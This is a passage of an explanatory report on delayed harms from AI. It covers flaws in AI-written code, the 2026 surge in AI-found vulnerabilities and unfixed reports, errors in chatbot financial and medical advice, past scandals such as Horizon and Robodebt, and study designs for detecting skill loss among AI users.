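*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries and attributed over 75% of the flaws to humans and the rest to AI. The two groups of flaws were about equally severe, but attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones.

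These shares are hard to trust because the researchers used a detector to infer authorship from the code, and it was right only 72% of the time. Their test results imply that it misclassifies about 29% of human code as AI code, so it could report a substantial AI share even if humans had written everything. It also attributes 60 to 68% of contributions throughout 2022 to AI, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

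Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts a flaw only if there is clear evidence that an AI tool introduced it. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it scanned 46,831 security advisories and confirmed 78 cases (about 0.2%), 43 of them of high or critical severity.

This count is certainly too low, because developers often remove the traces that AI tools leave and only 24% of the advisories came with a fix. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which appears to rely heavily on AI-written code. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of its more than 300 advisories. Even ten times the confirmed count would be under 2% of the advisories scanned.

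InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that confirmed cases rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Some of the rise may come from better tracing or more bug-hunting in general. But AI-written code is also new, and flaws take time to find, so its share of known flaws will lag behind its share of new code and make it look safer than it is.

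### How long flaws survive

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether problems introduced by AI coding assistants remain in the code. The researchers identified 302,600 changes that AI assistants had made to 6,299 GitHub projects and ran scanning tools on the code before and after each change. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of changes introduced at least one problem. When the researchers checked the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still there.

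That figure is weak evidence about security because almost 90% of the problems were "code smells", meaning clumsy code that is hard to maintain. The study also combines problems of different ages, so some of the surviving problems may be two years old and others only a week old. A problem can disappear because someone noticed it or because someone deleted the file for another reason.

AI-written code seems to stay in projects about as long as human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study of 182 projects in which developers removed lines written by AI agents at 1.11 times the rate for human lines, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents' code needed more corrective work.

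None of this shows how long a serious flaw in AI-written code will last, because nearly all such code is only a few years old. Human-written code gives some idea of how long a flaw can go undetected. In 2026, AI tools began to find severe flaws in it that had survived for more than a decade.

### The surge of 2026

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 new CVE entries from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical in severity also grew, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

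Where the age of the code is known, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common as in 2025. Most of that increase follows the overall surge in reports, and outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2 to 3% of entries. Still, people are reporting many flaws from very different deployment years in a single year, which would mislead anyone who estimates future claims from the past pace of reporting.

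Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, but most entries list no tool at all. Better evidence that AI is responsible comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected American firms early access to its bug-finding model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The number of flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, but repeating the comparison with a made-up launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

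How long the surge lasts depends on how many flaws remain. If few remain, the surge brings forward discoveries that would otherwise have been spread over many years, and a quiet period should follow. Earlier research found that discoveries declined after years of audits in the operating system OpenBSD, but found no clear decline in other mature software. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that flaws are running out. Meanwhile, developers keep adding new code, much of it written by AI.

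### The backlog of fixes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Lbath and colleagues compared how often reported flaws were fixed in different reporting programmes. The reports from OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot date from before AI bug-finding became widespread.

| Type of reporting | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the maintainers' own work | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
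| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

In the two Anthropic rows alone, 4,458 reports had no fix as of November 2026. Some are recent, and maintainers may still deal with them. The programmes also differ in how serious and accurate their reports are. But the low rate for syzbot shows that maintainers were already struggling with bulk reports before AI added to them.

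At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software vendors, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. This median leaves out flaws that vendors have not fixed, so it could stay steady even if unfixed reports were piling up.

Users then have to install the fix. In large organisations, an update can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Lbath and colleagues also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025.

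### Less damage, or the same damage sooner?

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 1.4% to 2.4% of them by late October 2026, depending on the type of firm.

The extra discoveries have not visibly added to the attacks. Both before and after the Glasswing firms received the model, they disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws overall. Mosk concludes in the abstract that AI helped defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them", but is more cautious in the detailed results. If defenders were fixing flaws first, attackers should have fewer secret flaws to use, but the number of attacks through previously unknown flaws has not fallen. A fall could take more than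 six months to appear, and the numbers are so small that a moderate change in either direction could go unnoticed.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that if defenders never find a flaw, attackers will eventually find and use it with probability *q*. If defenders find and publish it, attackers use it with probability *r*, but they can harm only the share *u* of systems that still lack the fix. If an attack does equal damage to each vulnerable system in both cases, early discovery reduces the expected damage when

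*r* × *u* < *q*.

With *r* at 1.5% and half of all systems unprotected, the left side is 0.75%, so finding flaws is worthwhile if attackers would otherwise have used more than about one in 130 of them.

Nobody knows *q*, but it is probably rising, so a flaw that defenders leave alone is less likely to stay dormant than it was a few years ago. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people independently find about 5.7% of secret flaws each year, though not all of those people are attackers. AI makes independent discovery more likely. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Attackers can also download capable models such as GLM 5.3, which came out four months after Glasswing began. On one test, it produced complete attacks in 12% of attempts, compared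 with 14% for Mythos Preview.

For software that updates itself, such as a web browser, *u* falls quickly, and early discovery very probably lowers total damage. The case for early discovery is much weaker for products that rarely receive updates. Mosk found that the exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products were mostly in devices such as routers and cameras, and that the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. A study that stops after three months would miss most of those attacks. For a device that will never receive a fix, publication may even cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

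## Bad advice and wrong decisions recognised only later

Unlike a dormant software flaw, bad advice can do damage without a trigger. But the victim may not notice the loss for decades, because they have nothing to compare their outcome with.

### Why people don't notice poor advice

A person who follows advice never sees how the alternative would have turned out. If a chatbot recommends a pension fund with high fees, the saver's balance still rises in most years. The growth lost to fees each year is small compared with ordinary market movements, and the saver may well be grateful for the help.

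Bad advice often goes unnoticed until the event it was meant to prepare for, such as retirement, an illness or a court case. Tax mistakes come to light if the tax office checks, which may be years later or never. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, including one about how to invest a £25,000 yearly ISA allowance. The limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. According to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could lead a saver to break the rules. A saver who spread the money over several providers might not find out until the tax office compared the providers' records.

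A person who follows bad estate tax advice could die without finding out that it was wrong. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* describes an audit in which AI systems gave obsolete answers about American estate tax. The exemption rose to $15 million per person in 2026. A family that relied on an older, lower figure might irrevocably give assets away to avoid a tax it would never have owed.

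Even a careful user cannot detect some faults, because they appear only when different users' answers are compared. MIT researchers found that an AI model suggested riskier investments to men than to women, according to WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). A woman who received the more cautious answer would see only her own case, as a rejected job applicant does.

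### How a small shortfall compounds

Suppose that a 35-year-old saves £5,000 at the end of each year for 30 years. A cheap fund would return 5% a year after charges. A chatbot instead recommends a fund that holds the same shares but charges one percentage point more, so it returns 4%. If the yearly saving is *C* and the return is *r*, the balance after *n* years is

*C* × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1) / *r*.

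| Years of saving | Balance at 5% | Balance at 4% | Shortfall | Shortfall as share of the 5% balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £27,600 | £27,100 | £500 | 2% |
| 10 | £62,900 | £60,000 | £2,900 | 5% |
| 20 | £165,300 | £148,900 | £16,400 | 10% |
| 30 | £332,200 | £280,400 | £51,800 | 16% |

At 65 the saver has £280,400 from payments of £150,000, which looks like a success. After ten of the thirty years, only about 6% of the final shortfall had appeared.

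The saver would not discover the problem by watching the balance, because real returns vary. If their standard deviation is 15 percentage points a year, the average over *n* years has a standard error of 15/√*n* points, so the saver would need more than 800 years of results to tell 4% from 5% with 95% confidence. Comparing the two funds' charges would reveal it in a few minutes. A saver who did this after ten years and switched would retire about £7,600 short instead of £51,800.

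The size of the loss also depends on what the saver would have done without the chatbot. Someone who would otherwise have left the money in a current account is better off with the expensive fund. The MIT study made this comparison by asking 1,000 adults to write prompts seeking financial advice, then simulating their lifetimes with and without the AI's answers. Following the advice generally left people with more savings. The AI did badly on particular problems, such as job loss, where it recommended spending cuts that the researchers thought too harsh and did not suggest drawing on emergency savings. A tool can therefore help most of its users and still give some of them advice that loses them a lot of money.

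### How often AI advice is wrong

AI advice has no single error rate, because tests differ in their questions, models and definitions of error. Many also test models that few people still use. *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* (Al-Sibai) describes poor results on 12 finance questions, but the models were ChatGPT-4o and its contemporaries. *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (Gies Business, 2026) reports on a study that compared two old versions of ChatGPT and found that the newer one was better at arithmetic but carried the same financial risks.

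Broad advice from chatbots is usually sound. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, from the University of Georgia, reports that when researchers put the same hypothetical cases to seven chatbots, the guidance was good overall. All seven suggested withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year, in line with traditional planning. Advice is less reliable when it depends on details the user hasn't given. The financial planner Danielle Harrison told WNYC about asking an AI model how to structure a family business. It confidently recommended one type of company, then changed its recommendation as Harrison supplied more facts. Harrison knew which facts to add, but most people asking such a question would not.

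*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested AI legal research tools sold to lawyers and found that they invented or misrepresented something in 17% to 33% of answers. If a lawyer cites an invented case in a court filing, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look it up, so the error may surface within weeks. Nobody has the same incentive to check what a chatbot told a tenant about a lease, so an error there may take longer to surface.

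People can reach wrong medical conclusions with a model that is accurate when tested alone. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. When the researchers entered the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But an error rate measured without real users can be far too low, because it excludes errors that occur when people forget to mention something or misunderstand.

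### How many people act on it

Surveys show that many people use AI for advice, but provide less information about what they do with the answers. WNYC reports that in a survey of 4,000 Americans by the data company JD Power, 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. The largest group of these users were people JD Power called "overextended", who had some debt and little room in their budgets, so a mistake might hurt them more. Gies Business cites an Experian survey in which 67% of Generation Z and 62% of millennials in the United States said they relied on ChatGPT for advice.

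More than a third of the AI users in JD Power's survey said the advice had helped them make smarter financial decisions. They make up at least 13% of everyone surveyed, which is the closest figure here to a count of people who acted on the advice. It is weak evidence that the decisions were good, because the saver with the expensive fund would probably have given the same answer.

Multiplying the share of people who use AI by a test's error rate would not give the number of victims. Some users ignore the advice or check it, some errors cost nothing, and test questions are often harder than the ones people ask. The chain from a wrong answer to a loss is

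losses = questions asked × share answered wrongly × share acted on × share that cause a loss.

Researchers have measured the second factor for particular sets of questions. They know much less about the last two.

### Losses on record

Documented losses from AI advice are few and mostly came to light quickly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger in November 2022 that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The passenger found out when the airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal awarded about C$812 in February 2024. The loss was easy to prove because the passenger had kept a screenshot and the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot.

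*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later he arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and was diagnosed with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what the chatbot had told him.

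Cases like these are a poor guide to the total number of people harmed by bad chatbot advice. They came to light because something went visibly wrong and the victim still remembered using a chatbot. If such advice left someone with too small a pension thirty years later, the mistake would not be obvious and the person would not remember using the chatbot.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users with the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). It also disputes the chatbot's reliability, citing an international study in which about 45% of answers to questions about world events contained errors or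 misrepresented the news (PPC Land). That figure does not measure the quality of financial or medical advice.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in June, after a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information, a spokesperson said the company took their concerns seriously and would "engage constructively".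 All the claims in these suits remain allegations.

Florida sued about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, but the alleged injuries happened at different times, so this interval doesn't measure the reporting lag for any particular injury. The suits also concern harms that families notice, such as a death or a delusion. If the same product had steered thousands of people into poor investments, there might be no lawsuit yet.

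### Four systems that made wrong decisions for years

Past automated decisions are better evidence of how long these delays last, because several cases have run from first use to compensation. In the table, official recognition means the first time a court, a parliamentary inquiry or the responsible agency accepted that the system had wronged people on a large scale.

| System | Start | First complaints | Official recognition | People harmed | Money paid so far |
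|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, British Post Office | September 1999 | By 2000 | 2019, High Court | About 1,000 convicted; over 13,300 compensated | Over £1.7 billion |
| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | By December 2016 | November 2019, government and Federal Court | About 433,000 with false debts | A$746 million in refunds and A$112 million in compensation; a further A$475 million due |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 for the risk model; harsh recoveries began earlier | By 2014 | December 2020, parliamentary inquiry | 43,753 recognised by the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion, including the cost of running the programme |
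| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | By 2015 | Late 2016, agency review | More than 40,000, by an early estimate | $20 million settlement, plus refunds |

Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS were not AI in today's sense. Horizon was buggy accounting software, and Post Office staff decided whom to prosecute. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority did use a model that learned from past cases, but only to choose which benefit applications officials should check. Officials then demanded back whole years of benefit over small mistakes, under a harsh reading of the law that courts upheld until 2019. These cases are evidence of how institutions respond to computer errors, but not of how often AI makes errors.

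The Robodebt error was simple enough to work out by hand. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but employers reported earnings for longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose that someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate earnings of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights and flag the person as having undeclared income while on benefits.

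The number of Robodebt victims depends on the definition. *Accountability and justice* counts 433,000 people with Robodebt debts, of whom about 381,000 were pursued for repayment. Reuters (2025) puts the government's total cost at A$2.4 billion. That is far more than the refunds and compensation in the table, and it appears to include debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them.

In all four cases, people complained long before any institution agreed with them. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that subpostmasters, who run local branches, began to complain almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but their complaints were not recognised for another 19 years. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week from September 2016. Within three months newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, but the government did not back down for nearly three years. Most of the delay therefore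 came after the victims had discovered the harm, while they were trying to convince others.

A subpostmaster accused of theft knows at once that something is wrong, but a saver who is £51,800 short because of bad advice gets no letter saying so. Victims of bad advice may suspect nothing for much longer and then face the same resistance from institutions.

The four cases don't show how long the delay typically is, however. They became famous partly because they went on for so long, and agencies that correct a mistake within weeks attract little attention. On the other hand, systems whose errors are still hidden are missing too.

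### Why recognition took so long

Alan Bates ran a post office in Llandudno, Wales, and had worked with electronic till systems before. In *First Witness Statement of Alan Bates* (2024), he says that Horizon showed a shortfall of over £6,000 in December 2000, about ten weeks after it was installed. He went through many metres of printed till receipts and traced about £5,000 of the shortfall to deposits that the system had recorded twice. He could not explain the remaining £1,182.81 because Horizon did not let him examine the transactions in enough detail.

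Bates wrote to the Post Office on 19 December. Its staff later visited but had no better access to the data than he did. In July 2001 the Post Office conceded that it had not found the specific cause, but still demanded £1,041.86. It wrote the sum off in March 2002 without telling him why, but mentioned that it had needed "a consistent response to all such cases". An internal voucher that Bates saw much later gave the reason as a disputed Horizon shortage. The Post Office had thus grouped these disputes together while each subpostmaster could see only one branch's accounts.

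Victims had trouble finding one another. The trade magazine Computer Weekly says Bates was the only person making the claim when he contacted it in 2004. A second subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, came forward in 2008, and by May 2009 the magazine had found five more. The subpostmasters' federation could have connected them much earlier. Bates says its local secretary told him that many others had similar problems, but the federation supported the Post Office. Another subpostmaster told Computer Weekly that a federation representative warned her, "Don't say anything or they will shut you down straight away."

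Institutions also trusted the computer more than the people who used it. The Inquiry found that in each prosecution the authorities asserted or implied that Horizon's data was wholly reliable. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses, and a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known. Every conviction made the next complaint easier to dismiss, since the Post Office could point to a growing list of subpostmasters whom courts had found dishonest.

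The Post Office and the Australian government both did not disclose information that might have settled the question. When an expert found faults in one Horizon case, the Post Office paid the subpostmaster and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. In Australia, department lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The proposal that went to the Cabinet left out averaging and stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the draft completed.

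Australian victims who appealed could win their own cases without helping anyone else. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but it kept using averaged income to claim debts from other people. Because the tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, other victims and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

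Official checks can lengthen the delay if they rely on the agency under investigation. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in early 2017 and had concerns about its legality, but accepted the departments' explanations. The ombudsman's April report concluded that the debts raised by the system were accurate on the information available. Ministers cited the report in response to critics for the next two years.

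### What brought the errors to light

Horizon's victims succeeded once they could act as a group. A single subpostmaster with a £35,000 shortfall could not match the Post Office's spending. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office spent more than £300,000 to defeat Castleton, whom it bankrupted. The victims formed an alliance in 2009, and by 2016 about 555 of them were ready to sue together. In the group case, a judge examined the software itself, and the claimants won two major judgments in 2019.

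In Australia, the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first claimant's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a ruling. But the case also led the department to ask for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who rejected averaging in September 2019. The government conceded the second case that November and ended the practice. The change was sudden because every debt rested on the same calculation.

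Michigan's agency reviewed 22,427 past fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In the Netherlands, a lawyer for the affected parents, journalists and two members of parliament forced the release of documents over several years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the parliamentary inquiry's findings came three years later and led the government to resign in January 2021.

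The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aimed several of its recommendations at these causes of delay. It called on the government to open the rules of automated systems to independent experts, to consider creating a body to audit those systems, and to publish tribunal rulings that raise significant points of law. Publishing the rules would have exposed the averaging error at once. Publication would help less with a chatbot, because its answers depend on how each user phrases the question, so proof that one person received bad advice is weak evidence of what another received.

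### Claims multiply after recognition

Victims continued to come forward long after the harm was officially recognised. The main Horizon scheme, for people who had covered false shortfalls but had no conviction, had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021, more than a year after the court judgments. By 31 July 2026 it had received another 12,192, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The final number will therefore be at least six times the March 2021 figure, and 413 of the claims arrived in the last month.

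Victims' ignorance of their losses explains only part of this increase. A television drama in January 2024 brought the scandal to a mass audience, and the government introduced a fixed offer of £75,000 for people who did not want a full assessment. By July 2026 more than 9,300 claimants had taken fixed awards. Some of them may have known about their losses for years but thought a claim was not worth the trouble. Anyone estimating unreported claims would have had to predict the drama and the offer as well as estimate the number of victims.

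Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reports that the government has since announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. Wrongly prosecuted postmasters have until summer 2027 to apply for compensation. The chair of the Horizon inquiry was still working on its remaining volumes in July 2026, according to *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026).

Australian victims face a similar wait. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved the extra A$475 million in June 2026. Fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

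### When mis-selling becomes a mass claim

The closest precedent for large-scale bad advice is the sale of payment protection insurance (PPI) by British banks, which involved no automated decisions. Banks sold PPI with loans and credit cards, and it was supposed to cover repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. They sold many policies to people who could never have claimed, such as the self-employed, and some customers did not know they had bought one. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, estimates that lenders sold as many as 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010.

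The mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI) stayed hidden for the same reasons that bad AI advice might. The premium was a small addition to a monthly payment. A customer who never fell ill never tested the policy, and one whose claim failed would probably blame the small print. Organisations that dealt with many customers began to see the pattern. The charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint to the competition authorities in 2005, and regulators began to fine lenders the following year.

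Mass claims came only after the rules changed. In 2010 the regulator told firms how to judge complaints about past sales and required them to look for systematic failings. The banks challenged this in court and lost in April 2011. Customers no longer had to prove their case from scratch, and claims companies advertised for millions of them. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided in *Plevin v Paragon* that a lender could also have treated a customer unfairly by hiding a very large commission, which allowed claims from people whose policies had otherwise suited them. Firms had paid out more than £38 billion by the time they finished handling the complaints made before the regulator's deadline of August 2019.

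The banks underestimated the cost. Lloyds Banking Group set aside £3.2 billion in 2011, and its bill eventually reached about £22 billion. As with the Horizon scheme, the final figure was more than six times the early one. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but in both, publicity and easier terms for claimants drove much of the growth, so no one could have predicted it from the early claims.

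Some conditions that made the PPI payout possible are missing for AI advice. Banks had charged for the policies and kept records of the sales, so a customer who had lost the paperwork could ask the lender to check its records. Regulators had authority over the sellers and could order refunds without a court case for each customer. A general chatbot may give its advice for free, outside financial regulation, in a conversation that the user later deletes. Legal deadlines could also expire before the user learns of the loss. A bank or broker that builds a chatbot into its own service is much more like the PPI sellers, because it has a customer, a transaction and usually a regulator that can make it review old conversations.

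## Measurements that reveal slow damage sooner

Most organisations judge an AI system by the work people produce while using it. Measures of that work can stay level for years while people's own skills decline, because improvements in the AI make up for the loss.

Suppose an AI system catches 80% of the errors in a set of documents, and a human reviewer catches half of those it misses. Together they catch 90%. Two years later the reviewer is out of practice and catches only a quarter of what the AI misses, which on its own would lower the joint rate to 85%. But if the developer has meanwhile raised the AI's share to 87%, the joint rate is still about 90%, and a manager who tracks only that rate won't notice the reviewer's decline.

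Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way of testing people who use AI to check factual claims, and much of it applies to other skills. Trattner warns against treating the gap between someone's scores with and without the tool as a measure of lost skill. In the example above, part of the gap comes from the better AI. To isolate the effect of past use, researchers have to test everyone later, without AI, and calculate

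effect of past AI use = (average later score of people who practised with AI) − (average later score of a comparison group).

### Periodic tests without AI

The simplest design is to test people without AI at regular intervals, starting before they begin using it. Trattner's protocol calls for new test items, since people may remember the old ones, and for a delay between the last use of AI and the test. The organisers must also specify what other help is allowed, because a test with ordinary web search measures a different ability from one without it.

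Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the task without AI and one that spends the same time on something unrelated. AI users could do better than people who had no practice and still do worse than those who practised unaided. In that case they learned something by using AI, but less than they would have learned by practising without it.

Without a comparison group, a falling score is hard to interpret. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, fell from week to week. The study had no group that went without AI throughout, so something else, such as fatigue with the task, could have caused the decline.

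In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months and gave them mathematical problems. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, as some people left and others joined, and there was no control group. A percentage based on 23 people has a margin of error of up to about 20 points, so a study of this size would detect only the largest changes in skill.

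Repeated tests can also prevent some of the skill loss they are meant to measure, because each test gives people some practice. This benefits the people tested, but their results will then understate the loss among untested colleagues. An organisation can reduce this problem by testing a different random sample each time. People who have lost the most skill may also be the most likely to skip a voluntary test.

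### Who tests unaided skill now

Airlines are the clearest example of routine testing. According to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months to check that using the autopilot has not eroded their skills. A test form from ILT, the Dutch transport inspectorate, requires pilots to fly an approach by hand with a simulated failure of one engine. Pilots must also fly an approach by hand without the flight director, a display that shows them how to steer, but only in the skill test and not in the recurring check. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends practices for manual flying to American airlines but does not require them.

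Even these tests may focus on the wrong skills. Trattner cites research on pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation mainly eroded thinking skills such as navigation and recalling procedures. A pilot who had lost some of these skills could still pass a test of hand-flying.

In medicine, routine testing of skill without AI is still mostly a proposal. The physician Robert Wachter suggested to the AAMC that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users instead of only giving answers. According to The Decoder, Omer Ahmad of University College London recommended monitoring performance and practicing regularly without AI. In October 2026, Sánchez was still calling for researchers to directly measure doctors' performance with and without AI.

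### Groups and periods without AI

A hospital can switch the AI off for some real cases instead of using artificial tests. Choosing those cases at random makes the patients examined with and without AI similar on average. The Polish colonoscopy study was possible because its four centres belonged to a trial in which the examination date determined whether a doctor had AI, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

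Comparing the two groups within one month shows only what the AI contributes that month. To detect a loss of skill, the hospital must compare doctors' unaided results with their own earlier ones or with those of doctors who never had the AI. The first comparison is also affected by anything else that changed over time, such as a new type of patient. The second requires some doctors to work without the AI for years.

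People may refuse to work without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment in August 2025 with 57 software developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The developers submitted tasks they intended to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR paid $50 an hour, compared with $150 in an earlier study. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

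In METR's study of speed, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Selection bias would be worse in a study of skill loss, since the people who refuse to work without AI may be those who have come to depend on it most. METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but might discourage even more of them from taking part.

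Patients in a no-AI group may lose a real benefit. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. A programme that screened 5,000 women a year without AI in order to monitor its staff could expect to find about seven fewer cancers among them. Some of those cancers would be found later, and the trial did not measure whether earlier detection saved lives. A hospital could reduce this loss by having radiologists record an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestions, although they might read less carefully if they knew the suggestions were coming.

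### How many cases a comparison needs

Slow damage is usually small at first, and small changes take many cases to detect. For two groups of equal size with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For the Polish fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the term in square brackets is 0.377 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so a study would need about 820 examinations before the AI was introduced and 820 after. Detecting a fall half as large, from 28.4% to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 in each period, roughly four times as many.

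Few doctors could be monitored individually this way. A doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them without AI, would need more than 16 years to reach 820 unaided examinations. Twenty such doctors together would need about ten months. A hospital can learn that a department is losing skill long before it can tell which doctors are affected.

The formula also assumes that every examination is independent. If a hospital compares two different sets of doctors, examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, and the number needed grows by a factor of

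1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ is the correlation between them. With 41 examinations per doctor and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.8, and 820 becomes about 1,480.

### Staggered roll-outs

An organisation that plans to give everyone the AI can still learn about its effects by choosing at random which branches, schools or wards start first, then comparing their later results with those of places still waiting. Sánchez mentions a trial of this kind in four stroke centres. Nobody has to go without the AI permanently, and those who wait would often have had to wait anyway.

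The design needs accurate starting dates and a way to link each person's exposure to later outcomes such as exam marks or missed diagnoses. The study of Chinese students had outcome data but relied on students' memories of when they started, and the students had chosen those dates themselves. System logs supply accurate dates, and assigning the dates by lottery keeps people from choosing their own.

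The main weakness of a staggered roll-out is that the comparison group disappears. If the roll-out takes 18 months and the harm takes three years to appear, even the last branches will have used the AI for 18 months by then, so researchers can compare only longer exposure with shorter exposure. An organisation that expects slow harm should keep a few branches waiting longer, although this delays the benefits for them. Linking records also raises privacy concerns, but this kind of comparison needs only the dates of use, the version of the AI and the outcome, not the content of conversations.

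### Deliberately planted errors

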